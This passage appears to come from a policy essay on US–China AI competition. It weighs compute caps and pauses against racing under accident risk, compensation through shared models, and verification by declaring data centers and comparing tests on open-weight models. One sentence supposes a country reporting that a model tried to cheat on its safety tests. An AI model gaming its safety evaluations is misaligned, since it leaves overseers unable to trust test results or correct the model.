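Defenders of a cap can reply that it does not have to affect both sides equally, so long as each government prefers it to racing. Fear of an accident can rescue a deal between sides that dispute the lead, and it also makes an exact figure for the lead less necessary. If B thought there was a 30 percent chance that racing would destroy everything, it would accept a freeze that left it with 0.3 of the prize, whether it expected to win 0.3 or 0.42 in a race without an accident, because the risk reduces even 0.42 to about 0.29.

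If B put the risk at only 10 percent, it would refuse the freeze whenever it expected to win more than a third of the prize. Gan calculates that a 12-month pause by both countries would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 80 percent to 27 percent. This result assumes a 75 percent risk for a leader that develops AI at full speed, which Gan treats as the upper end of a range. A government that thought the danger was much smaller would mainly notice the unequal terms.

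The leader could also compensate its rival. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could share access to the leading models, give each other a veto over new kinds of training run, or develop frontier AI in a joint project. With secure hardware, the rival could use a shared model privately without being able to copy its weights. The rival would then get the same access whether it had been three months behind or twelve. But the leader would have to give up most of its advantage, and an American government that thought it was a year ahead would demand more in return than one that thought it was three months ahead.

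The fairness objection is correct that no cap is neutral. But a cap makes the dispute easier to manage, because each government only has to decide whether, for every size of lead it considers plausible, the terms are better than racing.

### What dialogue can reveal

The two governments might reduce their uncertainty before they negotiate limits. Barnett recommends that they tell each other where their major AI data centers are and share updates on internal capabilities, partly so that each can learn whether the other is close to building something dangerous. The dialogue that began in 2026 could include these exchanges without inspectors.

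What a state says about its AI program is informative when its rival can check part of it. Suppose state B has ten large data centers and state A has secretly found seven of them. If B leaves one off its list without knowing which ones A has found, there is a 70 percent chance that A will notice. If B leaves off three, the chance that A has found none of them is only 1 in 120. A list that includes all seven therefore gives A some reason to believe what B says about the other sites. A claim about an internal model is much harder to check, because the model might not be released for months, if ever.

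Aarne and Petrie point out that if one country reported that a model had tried to cheat on its safety tests, the other might suspect a trick to slow it down. They therefore think hardware that could prove such reports true would be valuable.

Talks are more promising for disagreements that come from methods. American and Chinese testers can both download Kimi K3.1 Pro and run the same tasks on it, which would reveal no secrets because Moonshot has published the weights. If their scores differed, they could compare test conditions until they found the cause. Negotiators would then know how much of the dispute over public models came from the tests rather than the models, though not what either country was keeping private.
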